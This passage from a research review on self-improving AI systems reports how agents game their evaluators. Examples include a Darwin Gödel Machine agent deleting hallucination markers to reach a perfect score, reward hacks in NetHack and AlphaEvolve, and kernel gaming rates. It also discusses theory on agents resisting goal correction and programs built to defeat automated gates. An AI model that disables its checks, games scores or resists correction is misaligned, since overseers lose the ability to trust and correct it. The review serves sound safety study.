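
The two accounts describe the fix differently. Dharna and colleagues say that the labelling model then received only the code. Pourcel and colleagues say that it received the puzzle, a solution and a new description, which a language model wrote without access to the requested skills. In both accounts, the labelling model no longer received the generator's own claims. Pourcel and colleagues say only that their change mitigates the problem. They also checked the puzzles' variety using numerical representations that ACES had not used in its search.

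The difficulty score held up better because it depended on running programs, not on reading claims about them. But a test program could still game it by ignoring the proposed solution and accepting it at random 2% of the time. Over 50 attempts, it would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of accepting at least once. A puzzle that got through this way would score about 97 on average and look extremely hard. Pourcel and colleagues identified this trick but never saw the generator use it.

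A search can also fool its evaluator without making false claims. Rainbow Teaming, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. A classifier scored each answer by the probability that it was unsafe. Some of the strange prompts the search produced confused both the target model and the classifier, which began to label safe answers as unsafe, so the archive filled with prompts that did not work. The researchers replaced the classifier with a model that compared answers, which they found harder to fool.

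### How the Darwin Gödel Machine hid its hallucinations

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that their self-rewriting coding agent raised its score on SWE-bench Verified tasks from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds. In each round, an agent studied records of its past attempts, proposed a new feature for itself and built it. People set the goal and the measure, and the agent chose its own tasks and steps.

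In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to reduce one kind of hallucination. When a session's record grew very long, the agent's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a command and its supposed result without running the command. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever a tool actually ran. A model that imitated the record would tend to copy the markers into its text, and a checking program could find them there. On each task, an agent could get up to 1 point for avoiding hallucination and, if it did avoid it, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. Its final score was its average over three tasks.

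After 150 rounds, agent 114 had the highest score. It reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the code that logged the markers, although its instructions told it not to change them. The checking program then had no markers to detect, but the hallucinations continued. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without removing the logging. Its line had improved the logging and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool results from the model's output.

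If the researchers had chosen an agent by its score alone, they would have picked the one that cheated. They found the cheating by inspecting the agent's code. The system's archive keeps every version and its ancestors, which makes such changes easier to trace. The researchers do not report testing a fix in another run.

The checking functions were already hidden from the agents in this run. Zhang and colleagues say that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible, but they give no rates, so we can't tell how much hiding them helped. Hiding them could not fully protect the check because the agent's own code wrote the log used as evidence. A safer design would have a separate program run the tools and record every call.

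The experiment covered only three tasks, too few to show how often self-modifying agents cheat. It does show that an agent can defeat a hidden evaluator if the agent controls what the evaluator reads.

### Training on a model's own verdicts

A model can also supply the reward during training, which gives the trained system many chances to learn the evaluator's weaknesses. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers turned a language model's judgements of progress in the dungeon game NetHack into a numerical reward, then used it to train an agent to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down.

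The agent stayed on the first level of the game, but the environment's check counted 40% of its attempts as successes. The agent had killed and eaten a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. A monster next to the agent often came to look like the Oracle, and the check accepted it as the real one.

Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. The researchers suspected that the language model's reward helped the agent explore and reach unusual situations. Its judgements therefore made the agent better at exploiting a human-written check. Checking the monster's real identity instead of its appearance would have closed this loophole.

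A system can also exploit a learned reward. A team led by Paul Christiano at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model too hard to score well on a second model, which rated how positive a text was. The language model then turned every story into a wedding party, whatever the opening. The scoring model had learned from human rankings, but that did not prevent the failure.

When a model rewards its own answers, training can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose a model answers each question many times and rewards every answer that matches its most common one. On a question with two possible answers, training will usually make the right answer more likely if the model is right 60% of the time, but the wrong answer more likely if it is right only 40% of the time.

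In an invented set of 100 questions, the model starts at 60% on 70 questions and at 40% on the other 30. Its accuracy at the start is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%.

If training continues until every answer is unanimous, overall accuracy rises to 70%, but accuracy on the 30 harder questions falls from 40% to zero. The model now rewards itself as if it were always right. It could also reach perfect agreement by giving the same answer to every question, but its accuracy would then collapse.

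Correct answers from people can break this cycle. If people supply them for 10 of the 30 harder questions, training can correct the model on those 10 and bring accuracy to 80%. The model will still get the other 20 wrong unless what it learns from the 10 carries over. A model that sets its own tasks can also raise its success rate by choosing easier ones. ACES avoided this by rewarding puzzles that were hard but solvable.

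This example shows how drift can occur but not how often. The Darwin Gödel Machine does not show how often either, because its model's weights stayed fixed while the code around the model changed. The same is true of a more recent system that provides the best evidence against the idea that self-improvement increases gaming.

### A lineage that gamed less

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built by Weco AI to improve agents that work on machine-learning problems. Each accepted agent becomes the starting point for the next round of changes. The system can rewrite an agent's search method, its memory and how it chooses which solution to submit, but people fixed the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting a new version.

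While an agent works on a task, it sees only a public score. AIDE² then grades the submitted solution on private data, and a new version of the agent replaces the current one only if its average private grade is higher. An agent therefore gains little by merely fitting the public score.

In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the private grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on writing kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors), a kind of work that had played no part in the selection.

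Each agent tried to make a kernel faster in an isolated speed test. The researchers then put the kernel into the training program of a neural network to see whether the gain survived. They counted a case as gaming if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but either lost more than half of that speedup in training or crashed there. The results covered 38 pairs of kernels and training programs, with speeds averaged over three runs:

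| Agent | Rate of gaming | Number of cases out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Agent from step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Agent from step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Human-designed agent | 39% | 15 |

The case counts are calculated from the percentages. The fall from 21 to 12 is encouraging but not conclusive. If the two agents had worked on independent sets of cases, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large roughly one time in twenty. They worked on the same cases, so a case-by-case comparison would be more informative. The last agent leads the human-designed one by only three cases, which could easily be chance. All the improved agents also come from a single lineage, and another run might have turned out differently.

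The definition of gaming includes unintentional failures. A kernel tuned to one test input may be slow on others even if the agent was trying to write a generally useful one. An agent can also lower its gaming rate by producing fewer kernels that pass the speed test, so the rates are hard to interpret without the speedups.

Srikanth and colleagues say they do not know which rewrites caused the fall. One candidate is an instruction to prefer robust solutions, added to every request for code along with a reminder of the private evaluation. Another is the search method. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, which is likely to worsen the exploitation of a flawed score, while the later agent kept working on several approaches. A rule against suspiciously high scores is an unlikely cause, because when the researchers replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed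 which solution the agent selected.

Researchers could narrow down the cause by removing one change at a time from the final agent and repeating the kernel tests. For instance, if gaming returned to 55% without the reminder, that sentence in the prompt would account for most of the reduction, and a person could have added it to the starting agent.

The private grade probably contributed too. Srikanth and colleagues stress that the system never optimized for less gaming, but it did select agents whose solutions worked on data the agents had not seen, which is close to selecting against gaming. AIDE² is good evidence that an agent can rewrite itself without gaming more, as long as its evaluator stays out of reach. It is weaker evidence about systems that choose their own measures, because AIDE² did not choose the measures it was judged by.

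Even here, the separation was incomplete. One task's private scoring program crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the flawed evaluation rather than exploiting it. But the repair also protected the agent's own grade, so the system had a reason to make it whether or not it aimed to correct the evaluation. An agent that can correct a scoring program may also be able to alter it to raise its own score.

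### Scores that go out of date

An evaluator can also fail without gaming when its old verdicts no longer apply. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using programs that had to check permissions before acting. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them run more efficiently. One efficient edit made a program store each permission and check it again only when a local version number changed. The edited program passed every test at the time.

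The researchers then changed the rules so that one permission could depend on another elsewhere. Someone could now withdraw the original permission without changing the local version number, and the efficient program would keep acting as if it still had permission. New tests revealed the fault, but the search still ranked programs by the scores it had already stored. It kept unsafe programs in 22 of 48 histories, even though the archive in each of those 22 contained a correct program.

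In a matched comparison, one set of searches continued with the old scores and another set recalculated them under the new tests:

| Scores used | Unsafe on the updated tests | Unsafe on independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| Recalculated scores | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

Recalculation solved most of the problem but could not detect faults that the updated tests missed. For much the same reason, the Red Queen machine erases old scores when it replaces a reviewer. An anchor can also go out of date, so people have to revise it when their requirements change and then reapply it to work that passed before.

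Detecting a fault does not make a system safe if the faulty program keeps running. In a further test, some searches kept the current program whenever it and all its proposed replacements failed. With two newer models as editors, this happened in 14 cases and left an unsafe program in use each time. Returning to the original, correct program restored safety in all 14. This worked because the original still met the requirements. People would have to check that again after any change to the rules.

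### Comparing fixed, revised and anchored objectives

These cases differ in too many ways to show whether self-set objectives cause more or less gaming. A better experiment would compare three groups of runs that start with the same agent, model, tasks, computing budget and measure. In the first group, the measure would stay fixed. In the second, the system could revise the measure and decide whether each revision was an improvement. The third would work like the second, except that a revision would take effect only if it did at least as well on an anchor that the system could not change.

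At the end, people would judge the work with new tasks and tests that had played no part in any run, and inspect a sample without knowing which group it came from. Researchers could then compare three scores. The invented figures below show how they would tell whether gaming had disappeared or moved:

| Outcome | Original measure | System's final measure | Final human-run evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
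| Fixed measure, with gaming | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Revised measure, gaming reduced | 75 | 76 | 74 |
| Revised measure, gaming moved | 70 | 95 | 55 |

With the fixed measure, the system's score is 30 points too high. If revising the measure reduces gaming, the score on the original measure may fall, but the new measure matches the final evaluation and the work improves. If gaming has shifted to the new measure, the system appears to exploit the original loophole less, but its own measure overstates the result by 40 points. The anchored group would show how much of that gap outside judgements can close and whether they also prevent useful revisions.

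The experiment should separately vary whether the agents can read the scoring code and whether they can alter the records it uses. This would provide the rates missing from the Darwin Gödel Machine study and show whether hiding an evaluator helps much once its records are secure.

The study would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in gaming from 55% to 32%, researchers would need about 70 independent cases in each group. For a fall from 39% to 32%, they would need about 730 in each group. Cases from one run aren't independent, because they all depend on the same lineage, so the researchers would also need many separate runs.

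That takes a lot of computing time. When Srikanth and colleagues tested whether one of the discovered agents was better than the human-designed one at improving other agents, they had the resources for only three runs of each, and the result was inconclusive. Twenty runs in each of the three groups, at eight days per run, would take 480 days of running time, though researchers could do many of them in parallel. Shorter runs would reduce that total but could miss the problem, since a system may need many revisions before it finds a measure that is easy to satisfy.

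## What can be proved about systems that change their own goals

A proof can cover every self-modifying system that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has built, while experiments on a few systems can't show what all of them will do. But real systems may not meet a proof's assumptions. The main results concern whether a rational agent would choose to change its own goal, and whether an automated check could approve every real improvement to an agent and nothing else.

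### The argument that agents protect their goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their goals from change. He represents a goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. An agent chooses its actions by predicting how well they will serve its goal. Changing the goal is also an action, so the agent judges the change by its current goal. After the change, it would work towards something else, which usually makes the current goal less likely to be achieved.

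Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books until a mutation or a malicious suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. Judged by its original goal, few changes could be worse. Omohundro (2013) points out in *Rational agents have universal drives* that an agent can resist even a mild change. A robot that exists to win chess games would resist having to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

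The same robot would adopt a faster search algorithm, since that would help it win. Omohundro expects agents to rewrite their own code for reasons like this, and he doubts that a ban would stop them. An agent averse to changing its own code might build a second agent to do what it could not do itself.

He also lists three exceptions. An agent might have a utility function that depends on what its own utility function says, though nobody is likely to want such a system. If the function takes up a lot of storage, an agent might delete parts it doesn't expect to use. An agent might also add a desire for revenge to its goal and let its rivals see the change, so that they leave it alone. Agents may also accept a new goal to avoid something worse, such as being shut down.

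In each of these cases, the agent's present goal favours the change. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a test for this kind of incentive. The test takes the value of changing the goal, as judged by the present goal, and caps it at the value of keeping the goal. If the cap alters which actions are best, the agent had an incentive to tamper with its goal. Suppose that keeping the goal is worth 6 and adding a taste for revenge is worth 8, because rivals back off. The cap lowers the 8 to 6, so the two options now tie, which shows that the agent had an incentive to add the taste for revenge.

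Omohundro's argument doesn't rule out every kind of cheating. A chess robot might store its number of wins in a register (a small piece of memory). If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing, which tampers with the measure but leaves the goal unchanged. If its goal is instead to win games, increasing the number doesn't help.

### Judging the future by present or future goals

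*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) tests the argument in a formal model. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also chooses the utility function it will use next. In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets reward for making legal moves and for winning. It finds a bug that lets it enter a command instead of a move. The command makes its utility function return 1, the highest possible value, whatever happens on the board.

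Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it values the future. Every agent in the model sums expected utility over future steps, giving later steps less weight, as a reinforcement learner does with rewards. The agents differ in which utility function they use and in how they expect to act after a change.

A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at the time. A "realistic" agent judges the future by its current utility function and foresees that a new function would change its behaviour. An "ignorant" agent also uses its current function, but predicts that it will keep behaving as it does now.

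In an invented example, a coding agent has ten days to speed up a service. Its goal gives it 0.6 points for each full day of useful work and nothing for an idle day. On the first morning, it can switch to an easier goal that gives 1 point a day whatever it does. Switching uses up working time worth 0.1 points, and after the first day the agent would do no more useful work. If later days count for as much as earlier ones, the agents value their options as follows:

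| Kind of agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Realistic | Present | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Ignorant | Present | 6.0 | 5.9 |

Of the agents Everitt and colleagues study, only the hedonistic agent switches goals. They prove that it is always optimal for this agent to replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the maximum value. After that, its only remaining reasons to act may be to keep running and to stop anyone from restoring the old goal. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down, and the paper doesn't establish which.

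The ignorant agent keeps its goal only because switching takes time. If switching took no time, the agent would expect 6.0 points from either option and could switch by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that this kind of agent carries that risk. It might also switch for a small gain. If the easier goal came with a tool that added 0.1 points of work on the first day, the agent would expect 6.1 points from switching but get only 0.7 by its original goal.

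For the realistic agent, they prove that every version it turns itself into will act as well, by the original goal, as the original would have. Choosing a version that would do worse in some situation that could arise would lower the expected value, so an agent that chooses optimally won't do it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Designers therefore don't need to penalise self-modification, and a penalty might also discourage useful changes.

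An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that an agent modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues show that a realistic agent's changes to itself are harmless even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. They concede that it is nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, because these agents maximise the same quantity used to measure their performance.

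### What a stable goal doesn't guarantee

The theorem implies that a realistic agent will keep its original goal even if that goal is wrong. If the engineer discovers that she rewarded the wrong kind of speed, the agent will resist her correction for the same reason that it rejects the easier goal. This is the opposite of what people want from the robot in the off-switch game. An agent whose utility function changes as it learns about people's preferences may also have a reason to stop learning, because acting on its later preferences would not satisfy its present ones.

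An agent may also remove its own tendency to explore. It has to try unfamiliar actions to correct its beliefs about the world, but those actions usually lower its expected score. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies the broader danger that seemingly rational self-modifications can destroy the conditions an agent needs to learn.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a realistic agent tampering with the information its utility function receives. Everitt and colleagues note that the chess agent might change the chess program so that it gives a high reward without a win. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent that disabled its hallucination check did something similar, because it changed the evidence behind its score but not the scoring rule.

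The model also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will change it, and how. Few real systems could predict this reliably, especially when a change affects thousands of lines of code or the weights of a neural network.

### Whether a learning system can revise its final goal

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Totschnig (2020) rejects the claim that a rational agent can't revise its final goal. He argues that a general AI, one with a broad understanding of the world and of itself, could decide for itself what to pursue. Philosophers call this autonomy, a stronger sense of the word than the usual one in robotics, which is working towards a fixed goal without human guidance.

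He considers two familiar objections to the goal-preservation argument and finds neither decisive. The first is that people change the direction of their lives, so machines might too, but defenders of the argument can answer that people never had a single final goal. The second is that refusing to reconsider a goal seems unintelligent, but that may be a human prejudice about what intelligence looks like.

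His own objection is that a goal depends on how an agent understands the world. Suppose an AI aims to make as many paper clips as possible, and it uses up all the paper and all the people who could clip it. Whether the bent wires it produces are still paper clips depends on what the AI thinks a paper clip is, and this may change as it learns. More technical wording doesn't settle the matter, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, a modern reader would be unsure how to follow a goal that mentions phlogiston, a substance that chemists once used to explain fire.

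Software projects have the same problem on a smaller scale. An engineer might ask an agent for faster page loads, and the service might later become an app that never loads a whole page. The agent would then have to decide what the request means for the new design, even though its wording had not changed.

This is consistent with the theorem about realistic agents, whose utility functions assign a number to every possible history and so leave them nothing to interpret. Totschnig is discussing goals stated in words, and nobody knows how to turn most of those into such a complete function. The theorem therefore offers little assurance about an agent that works from a written request.

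Totschnig also argues that a general AI would understand that goals need reasons. It would adopt a goal only if the goal seemed valid in light of values it recognised, and those values would depend on its view of the world. He concludes that people need not fear an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but that they can't expect to keep an advanced AI under control by choosing its goal well.

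This second argument is weaker. An agent could know that people expect reasons for goals and still choose every action by its utility function. In Everitt and colleagues' model, new knowledge changes the agent's predictions but doesn't give it a reason to abandon its goal. Totschnig needs to show that an agent will stop pursuing a goal if it sees no justification for it, but he mostly assumes this.

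### Imperfect agents and fixed values

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Dennis (2020) replies to Totschnig. She agrees that a superintelligent system with a rigid idea of a paper clip is hard to imagine, but she doesn't think this proves that such a system is impossible. She also agrees that AI systems may change their goals, but her reason is different. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality, so every agent predicts imperfectly and may change its goal by mistake.

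The coding agent from the earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose it can install an update that would raise the value of its ten days' work from 6.0 to 6.6 points, but might also replace its goal and leave it with 0.5 points. If the probability of replacement is p, the update is worth

6.6 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p.

This is more than 6.0 as long as p is below about 10%. Even a realistic agent should therefore accept a small risk of losing its goal. If it estimates the risk at 1% when it is really 20%, it will install an update whose true value is only about 5.4.

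Dennis adds that many practical systems don't look for the action with the highest expected utility. They may settle for a good enough action because time is short, or choose a safe action over a risky one that is better on average. Such a system might deliberately change its utility function, so a proof about perfect maximisers doesn't cover it.

She disagrees with Totschnig's claim that an agent with a fixed utility function can't be fully autonomous. For example, a system might have the fixed purpose of serving humanity and the temporary goal of making paper clips. Once the world had enough paper clips, the system would choose something else to make. Most people would probably call such a system autonomous, although its highest purpose never changes.

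Dennis and Totschnig differ most on whether people could keep any control. If an AI discovers its own values, as Totschnig expects, people can't be sure what those values will be. Dennis replies that people might instead give it values it can't change, though they would first have to state them accurately. This arrangement resembles SAGA, in which scientists fix the goal and the system revises the measures below it. Neither Dennis nor Totschnig shows how likely an advanced system is to change its goals.

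### A program that defeats its gate

People can use a gate to decide which changes an agent makes to itself, instead of relying on the agent's own judgement. A gate is an evaluator, such as a test suite or an AI reviewer, that accepts or rejects each proposed change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied what a fully automated gate can guarantee.

They treat every agent as a program. The true score J(p) measures how well program p does what people want, even if no computer can calculate it. Replacing p with q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). The gate examines p and q and must always finish with a verdict. A gate is sound if, for every p and q,

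the gate accepts q ⇒ J(q) > J(p),

and complete if, for every p and q,

J(q) > J(p) ⇒ the gate accepts q.

Moser and colleagues prove that no automated gate can be both sound and complete. A sound gate approves only changes that are improvements, and a complete gate approves all such changes. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

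Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. The current program p outputs 0, so it scores 0. The proposed program q works as follows:

1. It runs the gate to find out whether the gate accepts the change from p to q.
2. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

The gate must either accept or reject q. If it accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate isn't sound. If it rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so the gate isn't complete.

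This requires q to have access to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that such a program exists. An ordinary program can do much the same by reading its own file and passing the text to the gate.

The proof also works for more realistic scores, as long as the score depends on what a program does rather than how it is written, and at least one possible program scores higher than another. For instance, a coding agent could contain one routine that repairs bugs and another that introduces them, and use the harmful routine only if the gate would accept the agent. Better measures can't remove this problem, because the theorem applies even if the gate's designers know exactly what they want. Skalse and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, concerns rewards that differ from what people want.

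Moser and colleagues contribute a concrete model of self-improvement and a program that defeats any given gate. They don't claim that the mathematics is new. Their result for gates is close to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide every question about what other programs do. They have also published machine-checkable versions of their three main theorems in Lean.

Engineers can keep soundness by giving up completeness. A gate might accept a change only if it comes with a formal proof of improvement, as in the original Gödel machine. This gate misses infinitely many real improvements. Showing that q is better than p requires a proof that p never outputs 1. If p runs forever, this may be true but unprovable in the gate's system.

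### Search, chance and secrecy

A company may need to find only one good change, rather than judge every proposal correctly. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a search program that receives the current program and the code that generates proposals. If the proposals include an improvement, the search program must find one, and it must never return a program that isn't an improvement.

A generator can defeat this too. It produces a list whose first entry is a new program q, followed only by copies of the current program p. When q runs, it checks what the search returns, then outputs 0 if the search returned q and 1 otherwise. If the search returns q or a copy of p, the result is no better than p. If it returns nothing, it has missed an improvement, because q then outputs 1.

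Letting the gate use chance doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips three coins and gives the right verdict with a probability of at least two thirds for every proposed change. Another program could run this gate on all eight possible outcomes of the flips and take the majority verdict. This program would always be right without using chance, which the first theorem rules out. The same reasoning applies to any number of flips, as long as the gate always stops.

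Hiding the gate's code can keep an agent from writing the program that defeats it, but such a program still exists. An agent may also learn to predict a hidden gate from its past verdicts or comments. A gate that changes after each use has a different weak point in each state. The theorem still applies when several agents divide the work, because a single program could simulate them all.

The construction fails if the proposals can't depend on the gate in any way. But the agent would then get no feedback on which of its changes the gate had rejected, which would make it much harder to improve its proposals.

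### Human reviewers and ordinary patches

These theorems apply only to fixed procedures that a computer can carry out, so they don't cover a gate that consults a person. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the automated loop.

The definitions imply that the theorems still apply when a person applies the rules. Suppose a reviewer approves every patch that passes the tests and gets at least 8 out of 10 from an AI judge. A program could apply the same rule, so for any fixed version of the tests and the judge, some change would defeat the rule. A person who uses judgement that no such rule captures might do better, but the theorems don't show that she will. She can still misunderstand a change or miss a fault.

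The theorems also concern the worst case. They show that every automated gate is wrong about at least one change, but not how often it will be wrong in practice. Most ordinary patches, such as a change to a payment page, don't run their own reviewer and then do the opposite of what it approved, so a gate could judge a million of them correctly without contradicting the proof.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) uses rates instead. Let δₙ be the risk that the gate takes on the nth change, and let TPRₙ, its true positive rate, be the share of good changes it accepts at that stage. For safe self-improvement that never ends, the paper requires

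Σδₙ < ∞ and ΣTPRₙ = ∞.

The total risk has to stay finite while the expected number of accepted improvements grows without limit. A constant risk of 0.1% per change fails the first condition because it adds up to one expected failure every 1,000 changes. If the risk of the nth change is instead 0.1% divided by n², the total stays below 0.2% however long the system runs. But the gate must then become ever stricter and still accept enough good changes to meet the second condition.

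For a run of N changes with a total risk budget of B, the paper gives an upper limit of N × TPR(B/N) on the number of accepted improvements, where TPR(B/N) is the highest acceptance rate for good changes possible at a risk of B/N per change. With 1,000 changes and a budget of 0.1, the allowed risk is 0.0001 per change. If the best test at that risk accepts 20% of good changes, the limit is 200. Engineers would have to estimate these rates for their own system, which is difficult when unsafe changes are rare.

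### What time limits make possible

Most real systems limit how long a test may run and how many proposals they consider. Moser and colleagues prove that such limits make a reliable search possible. They change the score so that a program gets 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The search runs the current program for at most T steps, then does the same with up to B proposals, limiting the time for generating each one. It returns the first proposal that scores higher than the current program.

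This search always finishes, returns only improvements in the new score, and returns one if it generates any in time. With T = 1,000 and B = 20, it needs at most 21,000 steps of testing. A program designed to defeat it would have to run the whole search within its own 1,000 steps, so it would run out of time and score 0.

The limits can vary from case to case as long as the search calculates them before testing starts. For agents that act in an environment, the guarantee also requires conditions such as a finite number of possible actions and observations, and exact probabilities for what happens next. A small simulation may meet these conditions, but a live service with unpredictable customers doesn't.

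### How the measured score can rise while the true score falls

The guarantee covers only what a program does within the time limit. Moser and colleagues show that a series of approved changes can therefore make a system steadily worse. In a small version of their example, a program has six tasks. Its true score is the number it eventually gets right, and its measured score is the number it gets right before the time limit.

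The first program, p₀, solves all six tasks but takes too long on each. Every update speeds up one task enough to meet the limit and makes the program fail another that it used to solve slowly:

| Program | Right within the limit | Right but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

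A gate that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts all three updates. In general, with 2k tasks, the measured score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. The gate can't detect this fall because wrong answers and slow correct answers both get a measured score of zero. No program in the series runs the gate or tries to deceive it.

Whether the system has become worse depends on what people want. If a payment has to finish within two seconds, a correct result after ten seconds may be worthless, and p₃ is the best of the four programs. If the program prepares annual accounts, few people would give up half the correct results to get the rest sooner.

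A longer time limit would reveal the loss, because p₀ would score 6 and p₃ only 3. Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit for most rounds and occasionally retesting with a longer one. The longer limit has the same weakness, since programs could lose correct answers that take even longer to produce. It is also unknown how quickly the true score could fall if an agent adapted its changes to the retesting schedule.

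## Can people specify and check work as fast as machines produce it?

Moser and colleagues' theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, but that person can add judgement only if they have time to consider the work. Davis and colleagues report that six to eight agents worked in parallel on the DocAble project and made about 200 commits a day. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take almost seven hours, more than one engineer could spare. Quality fell as the system grew, and the project came to rely more on automatic checks.

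### Learning what to ask for by watching results

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, improves a program over many rounds of variation and selection. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which scores every candidate and which AlphaEvolve can't modify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments.

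Most of the mathematicians began with a short description, let an assistant draft the setup, and corrected it after seeing some results. One avoided thinking too long about the request because correcting the assistant's guess was easier. The mathematicians often started a brief exploratory run, watched what it did, and restarted it with changes before letting a version run for days.

One problem involved slicing edges with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in a space of any dimension) as possible. The original score didn't show whether the search was getting closer to a better answer. The mathematician suggested partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions and still favour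 complete ones. Partial credit can itself create a loophole, as it did for the Lego arm.

Reward hacking was a frequent problem. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve created its own type of list and redefined "length" for it. Another participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The mathematicians closed such loopholes one at a time by adding constraints, changing penalties or requiring a second score, such as a count of violations.

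Before each run, a critique agent compared the setup with reward hacks the AlphaEvolve team already knew. It was good at catching the common ones, but new hacks still often appeared during the search. Bäuerle and colleagues don't say how many it caught or missed.

AlphaEvolve can generate tens of thousands of programs in one experiment, many of them thousands of lines long, which is more than the mathematicians using it could read. They kept control of the objective while mostly looking at score charts, the mathematical objects the programs produced and pictures of those objects. After the first day, they tended to check once a day or less.

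Several things made this easier than ordinary software work. A mathematician can often check a construction directly, whereas a shop owner can't tell from a picture that the agent counts the return period from the wrong day. The participants could also ask AlphaEvolve's developers for help, and they had no strict computing budget, so a badly specified run did little harm. Even so, some lost track of their many slightly different experiments and had to open each one to find out what they had changed.

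### Twice as many changes with less human review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company that encouraged its developers to use AI and did not limit how much they used. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code.

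The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably accounts for only part of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and allowed for company-wide changes, their main estimate was 1.46 times.

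The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't game the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. These checks make gaming unlikely, but they don't show how much the additional code achieved.

Human review didn't keep pace:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
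| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, so the number without human review grew more than the percentages suggest. For every 100 earlier pull requests, of which about 11 had no human review, the company now had about 310, of which about 99 had none. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

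Despite this, the usual signs of quality changed little. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because a large amount of code that visibly broke the product should have led to more reverts.

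The revert rate is much weaker evidence about gaming. Before anyone reverts a change, someone has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is better than repairing it. If an agent stores the answers to an engineer's recorded requests, the tests pass and the service reports no error, so nobody has an obvious reason to revert the work. Reverts can also miss unexploited security weaknesses and code that will be hard to maintain.

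A steady share of reverted changes can also hide a growing number of failures. Suppose a company goes from merging 1,000 changes a month and reverting 20 to merging 3,100 and reverting 62. The share is still 2%, but customers have encountered about three times as many bad changes. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change and found no significant increase, but that measure also depends on someone noticing the bug.

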